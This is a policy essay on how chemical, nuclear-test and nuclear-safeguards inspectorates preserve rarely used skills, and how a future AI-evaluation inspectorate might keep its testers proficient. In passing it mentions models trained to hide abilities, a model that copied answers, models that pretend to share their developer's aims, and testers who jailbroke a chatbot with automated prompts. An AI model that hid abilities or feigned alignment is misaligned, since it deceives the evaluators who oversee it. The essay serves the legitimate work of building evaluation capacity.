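Some international inspectorates already keep people ready for work they rarely or never do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must be able to investigate a suspected chemical weapons programme at short notice. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) trains people to search for traces of a secret nuclear explosion, although the treaty that would allow such a search is not yet in force. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites all the time, but its inspectors seldom find anything a state has hidden. The available evidence that these bodies carry out their training is much stronger than the evidence that the training preserves skill.

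### Inspections that no state has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW sends a team to the suspected site. A state can also request an investigation of alleged use, in which inspectors take samples and interview witnesses after a possible attack. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested either since the convention took effect in 1997. States also have milder options, such as a joint request for clarification. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) mentions one from March 2026 that involved France.

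Over the past decade, though, the inspectors have carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom under other arrangements. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that Syria's former government had hidden from them.

The skills are therefore probably less rusty than twenty-eight years without a request would suggest. An inspector who has taken samples and questioned witnesses in Syria has practised much of what an investigation of alleged use would require. She is less likely to have practised getting into a factory at short notice while the host government disputes access to each part of the site.

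The OPCW tries to fill such gaps with training. These are some of the courses and exercises that it held between October 2024 and May 2025:

| Training | Where and when | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Working safely around real chemical warfare agents | Slovakia, October 2024, and Serbia, March 2025 | 15 and 10 |
| Advanced scenarios with real agents | Slovakia, May 2025 | 13 |
| Setting up and running a mobile laboratory | Czech Republic, December 2024 | 10 |
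| Chemistry of the most tightly controlled chemicals | The Hague, October 2024 | 11 |
| Certification in analytical chemistry | OPCW technology centre, January 2025 | 5 |
| Workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use | December 2024 | 16 |
| Negotiation, with role-play | The Hague, April 2025 | 18 |

New inspectors must complete initial training and certification before they go on missions, and 11 did so in the year to July 2025. Some certificates also have to be renewed, much as pilots have to meet recency rules. Two analytical chemists, for example, recertified to keep their operational status.

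Live-agent training uses real chemical weapons agents instead of harmless substitutes. Any inspector who might have to work near such agents must take the basic course in detecting and safely handling them. In the advanced course, inspectors worked through complex scenarios that combined scouting a site, taking samples and keeping a chain of custody, the record of who has held each sample. A gap in this record makes the sample weak evidence, even if the chemical analysis is sound.

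In the mobile laboratory exercise, ten people did the whole job, from setting up the instruments and preparing samples to analysing them and interpreting the data. This seems sensible, because nearly all the airline pilots in Casner's experiment could tune their radios, but they had trouble with the steps that followed. A chemist who practised only switching on the instruments could have the same problem.

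For nearly all of this training, the OPCW reports who attended and what the course covered, but not how many people failed or how well they performed a year later. Its figures are evidence that the training takes place, but they don't measure how much skill it preserves. The advanced course comes closest to measuring this, because assessors evaluated the inspectors' work. The OPCW could learn how quickly these skills fade by putting the same people through a comparable scenario a year or two later and comparing the results.

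Trained inspectors may also be unable to reach the site. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 member states had not designated a point of entry for inspection teams, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the teams could use. Rehearsals also depend on funding. In October 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that late payments by member states, particularly the United States, might force it to curtail core activities, including deployments to Syria and technical assistance. Rehearsals for a type of inspection that nobody has ever requested would be easier to postpone than either of these.

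### Laboratories that must keep passing tests

Inspectors can analyse samples on site, but the OPCW also sends them to a network of designated laboratories. It keeps one list for environmental samples, such as soil and water, and another for biomedical samples, such as blood. It updates both lists after each round of proficiency testing.

In a proficiency test, the organiser knows the right answer and the laboratory does not. For environmental samples, the test works roughly like this:

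1. One laboratory prepares the samples and adds small amounts of chemicals that matter to the convention, such as a nerve agent's breakdown product. It leaves some samples clean.
2. The laboratories taking the test receive the samples without knowing what is in them and have 15 days to report what they found.
3. They must support each identification with results from at least two analytical techniques.
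4. The evaluators compare the reports with the known contents and give each laboratory a grade. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that was never there fails.

To be on the list, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and one B in its last three tests. A good laboratory that earned an A nine times out of ten and a B otherwise would meet this standard about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). A laboratory that earned an A only half the time would meet it 50% of the time, so it might pass one review but would probably lose its place soon.

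The severe penalty for a false alarm makes sense for an inspectorate, because a false report could lead one government to accuse another of a crime. Without the penalty, a laboratory could also improve its chances by reporting every chemical that might conceivably be present.

Of the measures these inspectorates use, proficiency tests give the most direct evidence of skill. A laboratory that passes has shown that it could analyse samples whose contents it did not know that month. A laboratory whose skill has faded will eventually fail, and the OPCW can then stop sending it samples. Taking the tests may also help to preserve the skill, since it is practice, but one cannot tell from good grades how much is due to the tests and how much to the laboratory's other activities.

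But the tests have limits. A laboratory knows when it is being tested and can give the work to its best chemist, so a pass is weak evidence of how well a colleague would do if they were on duty when real samples arrived. The organisers can also add to the samples only chemicals they have thought of. The grades measure laboratory analysis, not whether an inspector in the field would take the sample from the right place.

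### The seven-year limit

Professional staff at the OPCW can normally serve no more than seven years. OPCW (2025) reaffirms that it is a "non-career organisation" and repeats the convention's requirement to recruit from as many countries as possible. Regular departures help with this by opening posts for which other nationalities can apply. States may also like the limit because an inspector who will soon leave has less time to build up personal influence, and because a newcomer from industry may know current equipment better than someone who left industry fifteen years ago.

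It makes it harder to keep experienced people, however. Suppose that every inspector serves exactly seven years, that recruits arrive at a steady rate and that each needs two years to become proficient. At any time, 2/7 of the inspectors, or about 29%, are still learning. The two years are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Time needed to become proficient | Share still learning, with seven years' service | With fourteen years' service |
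|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% | 7% |
| 2 years | 29% | 14% |
| 3 years | 43% | 21% |

Inspectors also learn by going on inspections, so how quickly they learn depends on how much work there is. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) refers to an internal assessment that junior inspectors had fewer opportunities to gain experience during the COVID-19 pandemic and its aftermath. An inspector recruited in 2020 could still have been a beginner after two of his seven years of service. Automation would permanently take the same kind of routine work away from AI inspectors.

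Departures are not always steady either. In 2023, 35 OPCW inspectors reached the end of their regular service, including 21 team leaders. In a hypothetical inspectorate of 105 people that replaces 15 a year, where new inspectors take two years to learn the job, 30 people (29%) are normally learning at any time. If 35 leave in one year and 15 in the next, 50 people (48%) will be learning, and a challenge inspection could come that year.

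States have responded with a series of exceptions. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) let the director-general rehire former inspectors for up to three years if no other qualified candidate was available. Those rehired had to have been away for a full year and could make up no more than 20% of inspectors. States called this an exceptional measure that set no precedent for most other staff, but renewed it in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. During these renewals they dropped the full-year requirement, though some break in service is still necessary. In 2023 they also allowed the director-general to extend the service of up to ten staff members, one year at a time, for three years in a row.

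The March 2025 decision went further by allowing the director-general to fill up to 20 posts at any time with former staff of any kind whose service was subject to the limit. They can return only once under the policy and can serve another seven years. States will review the arrangement in 2027. They had in effect followed a precedent they ruled out just over ten years earlier, which suggests that the seven-year limit was causing real difficulty.

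Rehiring former inspectors can reduce the share of learners. If returning inspectors filled 20% of the posts and needed no retraining, the share in the example would fall from 29% to about 23% (0.8 × 2/7). But they probably do need some retraining. Under the 2025 decision, they should normally have been away for at least three years, long enough for a good deal of skill to fade or go out of date unless they spent the time in similar work. The director-general can waive this break when the organisation urgently needs someone. A veteran should still recover skill faster than a beginner can learn it, so rehiring is a reasonable way to get skill back, though keeping it in the first place would be simpler.

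The OPCW reports that rehiring inspectors has had a "noticeable positive impact" on its work, mainly because they share what they know with colleagues. This may well be true, but it is the judgement of the organisation's own management and isn't based on a comparison of teams with and without rehired inspectors. In the 2024 decision, states asked for mentoring, contributions to technical databases, and regular assessments of how well rehired inspectors pass on their knowledge. Mentoring seems more promising than databases for know-how that is hard to write down.

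### Stand-ins for inspectors who do not exist yet

The CTBTO has a harder problem because it has never carried out an inspection and cannot do so until the nuclear test ban takes effect. That requires ratification by 44 named states, nine of which still haven't ratified it. Once the ban is in effect, a state that suspected a secret nuclear explosion could ask for an on-site inspection, and a team would search the area for evidence such as radioactive gas or signs of underground damage.

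Until then, the organisation trains surrogate inspectors, people whom signatory states nominate to act as inspectors in training and exercises. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 140 people on the roster and another 96 in training, from 74 states. Such a roster costs less than a standing corps, and states that may one day be inspected get to know the methods. But its members have no colleagues who have done the job to learn from, so the main danger, in the terms used earlier, is skill never acquired.

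Every surrogate inspector on the roster has to requalify. From October to December 2025, the CTBTO moved all of them to "pending refresher" status until they had completed two timed online assessments, one on the introductory training and one on the advanced course. Those who passed became "rostered" again for the next cycle. Testing them is better than counting attendance because it can show who has forgotten the material.

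But an online assessment mainly tests knowledge, so a surrogate inspector could pass it without having touched a radiation detector for years. The CTBTO also offers practical sessions, and 45 experts from 21 states handled inspection equipment at its training centre near Vienna in 2025. The annual report does not give the refresher's pass rate or compare results with performance in the field. If roster members' scores predicted their performance in an exercise, the CTBTO would have good reason to rely on the cheaper online test.

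The CTBTO's analysts, by contrast, practise daily. Monitoring stations around the world record vibrations and sounds, software groups these signals into possible events, and analysts check and correct the results before issuing a bulletin. In 2025 a working group of member states agreed that NET-VISA, a newer program based on machine learning, should replace this software as the starting point for the analysts' work. The analysts keep their role, so they still get practice even though the first pass is automated. As the software improves, however, they will have fewer mistakes to correct, and the CTBTO would need to check whether they still notice those that remain.

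### Three large exercises in eighteen years

The surrogate inspectors' best chance to practise a whole inspection is an Integrated Field Exercise. The CTBTO has organised only three, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. The exercises are meant to test almost every part of an inspection together, including search techniques, data handling and logistics (CTBTO, 2025).

Sri Lanka was to host the third exercise but withdrew in February 2025, and the CTBTO turned to an offer Namibia had made in 2022. The exercise moved to 2026, twelve years after the one in Jordan. If the CTBTO's roster had a seven-year limit like the OPCW's, someone could have joined in 2015 and left in 2022 without taking part in a full exercise.

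The exercise in Namibia began on 10 October 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took part and that the organisers shipped in around 150 tonnes of equipment. The teams set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that by mid-October they had started to search about 900 square kilometres for planted sites.

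Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, described how the exercise was set up in an interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. An international group wrote the scenario and placed physical evidence and other objects in the desert, without using nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, while others played the state under inspection and the states that had requested the inspection. Floyd argued that such realism is useful because nobody can foresee everything on paper.

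Having people play the host state is probably the most valuable part of the exercise. Inspectors can practise using a detector in a car park in Vienna, but to practise persuading an unwilling official to let them use it, they need someone to play the official.

A successful inspection exercise would show what selected people can do after long preparation, but a real request would reach people who had not been expecting it. The organisers of the nuclear-test verification exercise in Namibia announced its dates almost a year in advance. They also gave the team leaders a course on reporting, two days of leadership training in London and two online mentoring sessions. Even a success would therefore be too little to prove whether the inspection system can deliver when needed, although Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported on 5 November that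 the exercise, due to continue until 20 November, would do so.

An exercise with planted evidence could work well as a proficiency test for a whole team. The organisers know what they planted, so the external evaluators can count what the inspectors found, what they missed and what they reported that wasn't there. If the evaluators also recorded when each person had last practised, they could begin to see how performance changes with time since practice.

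So far, the clearest published benefits of these exercises are to the organisation. After a smaller preparatory exercise in Hungary in 2024, the CTBTO improved the power supply at its field base and bought containers that would let it send more equipment by cargo aircraft. It tracks each lesson until someone has dealt with it. These improvements matter because a team can't use its skills without electricity, but they don't show that inspectors stayed proficient between exercises. With gaps of six and twelve years, the exercises alone probably didn't keep them proficient.

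### Knowing the reason for a procedure

IAEA inspectors regularly count and measure nuclear material and check the seals and cameras used to monitor it. The skill they rarely use is noticing that something is wrong at a site whose paperwork is in order.

Iraq is the best-known example of what routine inspection can miss. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad and checked the material that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha. The rules had largely confined the earlier inspectors to declared material, so they could complete every required check and learn nothing about undeclared work in nearby buildings, and they did not necessarily lack skill. The IAEA later obtained wider powers from many states and began to train inspectors in observation.

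A related concern is that newer inspectors follow procedures without knowing the reasons for them. Suppose an inspector has to choose at random which containers of uranium to measure, so that the operator can't prepare a few good ones and hide a shortage in the rest. If the operator offers to save time by bringing out the nearest containers, an inspector who knows the reason for the random choice will refuse, but one who knows only that the form requires ten measurements may accept. The completed form won't show that the containers weren't chosen at random.

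People who helped design a procedure usually know such reasons, but they eventually retire. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the IAEA would lose many experienced inspectors and managers to retirement within five years.

New IAEA inspectors take an introductory course that lasts for months and includes practice at nuclear facilities, where they can ask why they are doing each step. When staff are about to leave, managers try to identify what they know that others will need, and to have it recorded or passed on before they go. Recording the reasons along with the steps takes little effort and is surely worth doing. But some of what experienced people know does not make it into documents, as MacKenzie and Spinardi found among weapons designers.

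These programmes show that the IAEA takes the problem seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that an inspector trained this year understands the procedures as well as one who helped to write them. After a retiring inspector is interviewed, somebody still has to learn from the interview. The IAEA could test inspectors' understanding by staging an inspection in which following the procedure to the letter would miss the deception. For instance, the operator could keep offering the nearest containers, and the IAEA could count how many inspectors object.

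## How an AI inspectorate could keep its staff able to test

No inspectorate could keep all its staff in practice at everything they might have to do. The OPCW and the CTBTO already have to choose what to rehearse, and an AI inspectorate would too. It could let some testing skills lapse on purpose and use its training time for the rest.

### Which skills may lapse

A skill can lapse safely if people would notice the loss at once and could relearn the skill before they needed it. It can also lapse if another body could supply it in time and the states involved would accept that body's help. Three skills used in testing models give quite different results:

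| Skill | Would anyone notice the loss? | Time to relearn | Who else could supply it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scripts to run a familiar test | Yes, because the test won't run | Days | AI agents, published toolkits | Let it lapse |
| Noticing faults in raw transcripts | Probably not | Months | National institutes, if states trust them | Keep it in every inspector |
| Elicitation | Seldom | Weeks or months, again for each new kind of model | Developers, who have a stake in the result | Keep it in a core team |

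Nobody has measured how long testers take to relearn these skills, so the times are guesses.

Everyone who signs findings needs to be able to read transcripts, because an inspector who can no longer spot a fault in one will approve the faulty result and nobody will know. Forgetting how to write a script matters less, because she can ask an agent for one and see within minutes whether it works.

Poor elicitation is also hard to notice, because the low score it produces looks like the score of a weak model. The developer usually knows best how to get good performance from its own model, but under an agreement that limits what models can do, it would have a reason to prefer a low score. A core team of perhaps ten inspectors could keep up with each new kind of model, while their colleagues learned enough to question the team's work.

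People would probably keep designing tests, but regular practice does not guarantee good design. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI criticised tests of whether models secretly do things that people don't want. Many of the tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions, although their designers worked on such tests regularly. Designers need criticism from outside their team as well as practice.

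### The measures and the evidence for them

Eight measures could help preserve the skills worth keeping. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on people who evaluate AI models, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of work.

| Measure | Problem it mainly addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations run by hand | Skill decay | Fairly good: practice helped instrument pilots in a trial |
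| Predicting before seeing the machine's result | Automation bias | Indirect |
| Seeded faults | Automation bias and reduced effort | They can measure detection, but may not improve it |
| Proficiency tests between institutes | Any loss that nobody has noticed | Long use in chemical laboratories |
| Practice on open-weight or retired models | Skill decay | Only a proposal |
| Apprenticeship | Skill never acquired | Indirect: laser builders, and trials of learning with AI |
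| Secondments | Outdated skill | Only a proposal |
| Reserve of outside experts | Missing specialists | The OPCW's own favourable view of rehiring inspectors |

### Running some evaluations by hand

An inspectorate could require its staff to carry out a fixed number of evaluations each year without AI agents. The inspectors would build the harness, run the attempts and read all the transcripts themselves, though they could still use ordinary software. They would run far fewer attempts than an automated test does. Ten attempts with thirty-page transcripts would give a team a manageable 300 pages to read.

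Suppose the inspectorate has 40 inspectors who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 64,000 hours in all. A hand-run evaluation takes a team of four 400 hours, which is 100 hours each. If the inspectorate gives 10% of its time to this work, it has 6,400 hours, enough for 16 evaluations. Those provide 64 places for 40 people, so each inspector takes part 1.6 times a year, or every 7.5 months. In general, if each inspector takes part every m months, the share of staff time is:

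(100 × 12/m) / 1,600 = 0.75/m

The last column below uses the illustrative decay curve from earlier, in which 70% of a skill remains after four months. The column also assumes that each evaluation fully restores the skill.

| Each inspector takes part every | Evaluations a year | Share of staff time | Skill left just before the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months | 16 | 10% | 51% |
| 6 months | 20 | 12.5% | 59% |
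| 4 months | 30 | 18.75% | 70% |
| 2.5 months | 48 | 30% | 80% |

If that curve were right, 10% of staff time would not be enough, and keeping everyone at 80% would take nearly a third of the inspectorate's work. Veterans probably lose skill more slowly than the curve assumes. An inspectorate could start at 12.5%, which matches the six months in the American rule for instrument pilots, and adjust the figure once it had measured how quickly its own staff lose skill. Shorter exercises could fill the gaps. For example, reading raw transcripts one day a month would take 96 hours a year, or 6% of an inspector's time.

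The figures also don't show how team members divide the work. If one member of each team builds the harness, another handles elicitation and the others read transcripts, an inspector who changes roles each time might build a harness only once in 30 months. Team members should therefore share each job, or each inspector should occasionally run a small test alone from start to finish.

An AI inspectorate would find it easier to fund regular testing by its inspectors than to free up their time for it. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* reports that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. At the midpoint of $105,000, 10% of the time of 40 inspectors costs $420,000 in salaries. Running the models could cost about as much. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* reports that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on a single hacking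 benchmark, ExploitBench. At an assumed $30,000 each, 16 evaluations would cost $480,000.

Inspectors could check many more results in those 6,400 hours if they used AI, and the evaluations they ran by hand would catch few errors. If 3% of automated results were faulty and the inspectors repeated 16 at random, they would have only a 39% chance of including a faulty one. The inspectorate would therefore have to justify the hours as training.

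### Predicting before seeing the machine's result

Before opening an automated result, an inspector could write down what she expects. For a network attack, she might give a 70% chance that the model will complete the attack at least once and name the step where it is most likely to get stuck. She could then read a few transcripts and record her own verdict before seeing the software's.

The first part trains her sense of what is normal by showing her when she was wrong. The second protects her judgement from the software's influence. In Park and colleagues' study, auditors often accepted an AI's verdicts, but the study did not test whether making their own judgement first would have helped.

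An inspectorate could score each prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. An inspector who said 70% would score 0.09 if the model succeeded and 0.49 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would always score 0.25. Two predictions a week, at 15 minutes each, would take 23 hours over a 46-week year, or about 1.4% of an inspector's time. Reading transcripts to reach independent verdicts would take longer.

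However, an inspector could earn a good score by assuming that each new model will do slightly better than the last. Asking inspectors to predict where and why the model will fail makes this harder. Independent judgement also adds to their workload. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. An inspectorate should therefore ask for independent verdicts on only a sample of results.

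### Seeded faults and the risk to trust

The inspectorate could plant faults by reversing a scorer's verdict, removing a tool from a harness, or adding a transcript in which the model had copied the answer. It would then count how many of these its inspectors found, which would give it the share of faults they spot. It needs that share to work out how many results to check.

Researchers have long planted faults to measure how well people detect them. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on people who monitor automated systems, describes an early study in which Miller and Elkind (1967) secretly changed how strongly a system responded to its controls, or in which direction. The review calls research on this problem sparse, so an inspectorate that planted faults would have to find out for itself whether the practice kept people alert or only measured how alert they were.

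The measurement is imprecise for individuals. An inspector who finds 12 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate of 60%, but her true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If all 40 inspectors together find 480 of 800, the inspectorate knows its average rate to within about three or four percentage points, provided the faults are varied enough. The inspectorate should use the results to decide on training for everyone and be cautious about judging any one inspector by them.

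Bainbridge warned that deliberately causing failures in an automated system destroys operators' trust in it. That warning applies only partly to planting faults to test people who check evaluation results. A plant operator has to deal with a real failure of the system he relies on, whereas a planted fault changes only a copy of a finished result, so the evaluation software makes no more mistakes than before.

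Planted faults could make inspectors think the software is less reliable than it is. If 3% of results contain real faults and the inspectorate plants faults in another 5%, inspectors will find that about 8% of results are wrong, and the software will seem to make nearly three times as many errors as it does. To correct this impression, the inspectorate should reveal each planted fault as soon as the inspector has given her verdict, and publish the software's real error rate.

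Planted faults could damage trust in two other ways. Inspectors who get used to them may assume that a real problem is a drill, so nobody should plant false security alerts while a model is running. A state accused of breaking the rules could also claim that the evidence was a planted fault left in by mistake. The inspectorate could give a sealed list of the planted faults to an official outside the testing team, who would check every finding against it before release.

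### Proficiency tests between institutes

Seeded faults test an inspectorate's staff on problems set by their own colleagues. In a proficiency test, another institute would set the problem. It could train a model to hide an ability unless someone prompts it in a certain way, then ask the other institutes what the model can do. The test should also include a model with nothing hidden, so that institutes lose marks for false alarms, as chemical laboratories do in their proficiency tests.

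The ten members of the international network of institutes could take turns organising the test. With two rounds a year, each would organise one every five years. If taking part in a round took a team of four 400 hours in total, two rounds would take up 800 hours a year, or 1.25% of the working time of an inspectorate of 40 people. An outside check on its staff's ability would be well worth that time.

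Governments could also act on grades. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes accrediting auditors of AI companies, with several grades of certificate, endorsements for specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Auditors could show that they deserved a certificate by passing proficiency tests, but not by listing the courses they had attended.

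A chemical laboratory can weigh out a known amount of a substance, but nobody knows the full ability of a real AI model. The organiser knows only the abilities it has hidden, and a team that is good at finding those may be worse at judging natural ones. Institutes that all used the same tools could all make the same mistake, and the test would reveal it only if the organiser had thought of it. At a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, for example, members of the network discussed evaluation tools, including AISI's newly released "Engineering Playbook". Sharing good tools is sensible, but some teams should take each test with different ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a result deserves more confidence when evaluators using different approaches agree on it, and that disagreement can reveal vague definitions.

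### Practice models that are not too old

Inspectors need models to practise on, and a developer may not want to lend them its newest one. They could instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or models that companies no longer sell, if the companies agreed to keep them available. Inspectors could compare their results with published ones and take as long as they needed.

Open-weight models are recent enough to be useful. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An inspector who runs an open-weight model herself can also read all the reasoning it writes, whereas Chen and colleagues report that leading companies now give outsiders only summaries of their models' reasoning. The main costs are computing and a sealed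 environment, which is needed because an open-weight model without safeguards could attack real systems.

Retired models are better for beginners than for experts, who need to keep up with new ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely remained valid since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. An inspector who stayed for seven years would see three to 14 of these cycles. If she ran an evaluation by hand every 7.5 months and AI was changing every six, she could miss a whole generation of models while still meeting her quota. At least half of each inspector's practice should therefore be on recent models.

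Test methods need expiry dates as well. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. An inspectorate could apply the same rule to its tests. For instance, a test harness built for models that work alone would need a new review once agents began working in swarms.

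### Apprenticeship before automation

Recruits who have never built a test would need an apprenticeship as well as these measures, at first without an AI reader. Park and colleagues divide auditing tasks into those that AI does, those it helps with and those reserved for people. An inspectorate could put nearly every task in the last group for first-year staff and let them use more AI as they passed tests without its help.

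This would reverse the usual order. In its guide, NAAIMES expects new outside evaluators to start with automated evaluations, and it concentrates on ready-made ones. That is a reasonable way for a new organisation to produce sound results quickly, but an evaluator who starts with ready-made tests may learn to run them without learning why their designers built them that way.

Apprenticeship uses up much of the practice time. With 40 inspectors who each stay for seven years, about six recruits arrive each year. If each recruit takes part in four hand-run evaluations in the first year, recruits fill 24 of the 64 places. The other 34 inspectors share the remaining 40 places, so each gets a turn every ten months instead of every 7.5. The inspectorate would have to raise the 10% or accept that its experienced inspectors would be less practised. It might also lose recruits to better-paid jobs as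 soon as it had trained them.

### Pay and the work itself

Senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That is roughly four to 38 times what arms inspectors earn. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* gives a lower range of $300,000 to $650,000 for senior AI staff more generally. It quotes a technology company executive who says posts that once took two to three months to fill now take four to six months or more.

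Even high pay may not attract enough skilled staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent, not money. Paying 40 inspectors $503,000 each would cost about $20 million a year, compared with $4.2 million at $105,000 each. The larger sum is about twice CAISI's annual budget, which The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts at about $10 million. An inspectorate could pay market salaries only if governments treated it as a security expense.

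Some people will accept less money for interesting work. The New York Times describes Xander Davies, who leads a team at AISI that tries to break models' safeguards, and who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. One example doesn't prove that an inspectorate could fill 40 posts, but the nature of the work clearly matters. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought that a boring job with heavy responsibility, and no chance to gain or keep the skill it required, was one of the worst kinds. An inspector who only approved automated reports would have such a job. Running evaluations by hand might therefore help an inspectorate retain its staff as well as maintain their skills.

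Andersson Sundén and colleagues also blame the OPCW's seven-year limit for a loss of expertise. An AI inspectorate could avoid that limit and still keep its staff up to date by sending them to work elsewhere for a while.

### Secondments and divided loyalties

A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation. An inspector might spend six months at a national institute or an AI company, working on models that the inspectorate had not yet tested. If each inspector did this every four years, five of the 40 would be away at any time. That is 12.5% of staff time, the same share that a hand-run evaluation every six months would take, but the seconded inspectors would still do useful work for their hosts.

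An inspector who has worked at a company may be too lenient with it, especially if she hopes to return at several times her salary. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. The right length is debatable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit, calls the independence criteria for outside experts in draft European rules too weak because they look back only 12 months for ties such as shared staff and contracts.

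A waiting period would bar few inspectors from testing any one company's models if the inspectorate spread its secondments widely. If the ten people seconded each year were split equally among five companies, a 12-month waiting period would bar about two inspectors per company. But if both belonged to the ten-person elicitation team, that team would lose a fifth of its members when testing that company's models.

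An organisation's ties to AI companies are harder to manage than an individual's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first outside evaluator was to be Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that outside evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR states that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund that AI companies would pay into, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it assesses.

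Secrecy may also limit what an inspector can bring back from a secondment. Anthropic lets a METR team work inside the company, but METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see that team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If an inspectorate accepted the same separation, a returning inspector would be more skilled but could not share some of what she had learned with her colleagues. The secondment agreement should therefore let her share testing methods, even where she must keep details of the models secret.

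Seconding inspectors to national institutes reduces the risk of commercial conflicts of interest but not of political ones. China might well distrust an inspector who had just spent six months at CAISI. Secondments to institutes in several countries would reduce but not eliminate this problem.

### A reserve of outside experts

An inspectorate would need some kinds of knowledge, such as how a particular industrial control system works, too rarely to employ a specialist. It could keep a list of outside experts who had agreed in advance to help with disputed results. If 30 experts each spent ten eight-hour days a year on training, the total would be 2,400 hours, equivalent to the working time of one and a half inspectors.

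Government bodies already use outside help of this kind. METR works with AISI and gives technical support to the European Commission's AI Office, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations combine their staff when none has all the expertise a job needs.

But in a crisis, everybody would probably call the same people. METR had about 35 employees when it was struggling to hire, and six now work inside Anthropic. It also investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI and has taken on the investigation of Anthropic's incidents. A reserve of such people could be busy just when an inspectorate needed it. The inspectorate should therefore ask reservists how many other bodies could call on them, and invite states to approve the reservists before any dispute begins. Reservists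 can lose skill too, so they should take the same unaided tests as the permanent staff.

### What institutes and evaluators do about skill now

AISI has the strongest base among the national institutes, with roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government backing. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They questioned it in various ways, and when it refused, they used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts until it complied. This mix of manual and automated testing gives them some regular practice.

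Other institutes have less to build on. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports. A training programme that takes years to show results would be hard to maintain if an institute's heads kept leaving so soon.

In mid-2026, the European Union was still working out what to require of outside evaluators who test the most powerful models. That June, the EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts what qualifications and independence the Office should require. Such requirements could include a test of skill, but an organisation could meet many of them with degrees and past projects.

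In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's, and the companies have begun to carry this out. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company computers and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. Clubic adds that Anthropic expects its evaluators to understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. That is the right skill to require when choosing evaluators, but the requirement doesn't include a plan for keeping them in practice.

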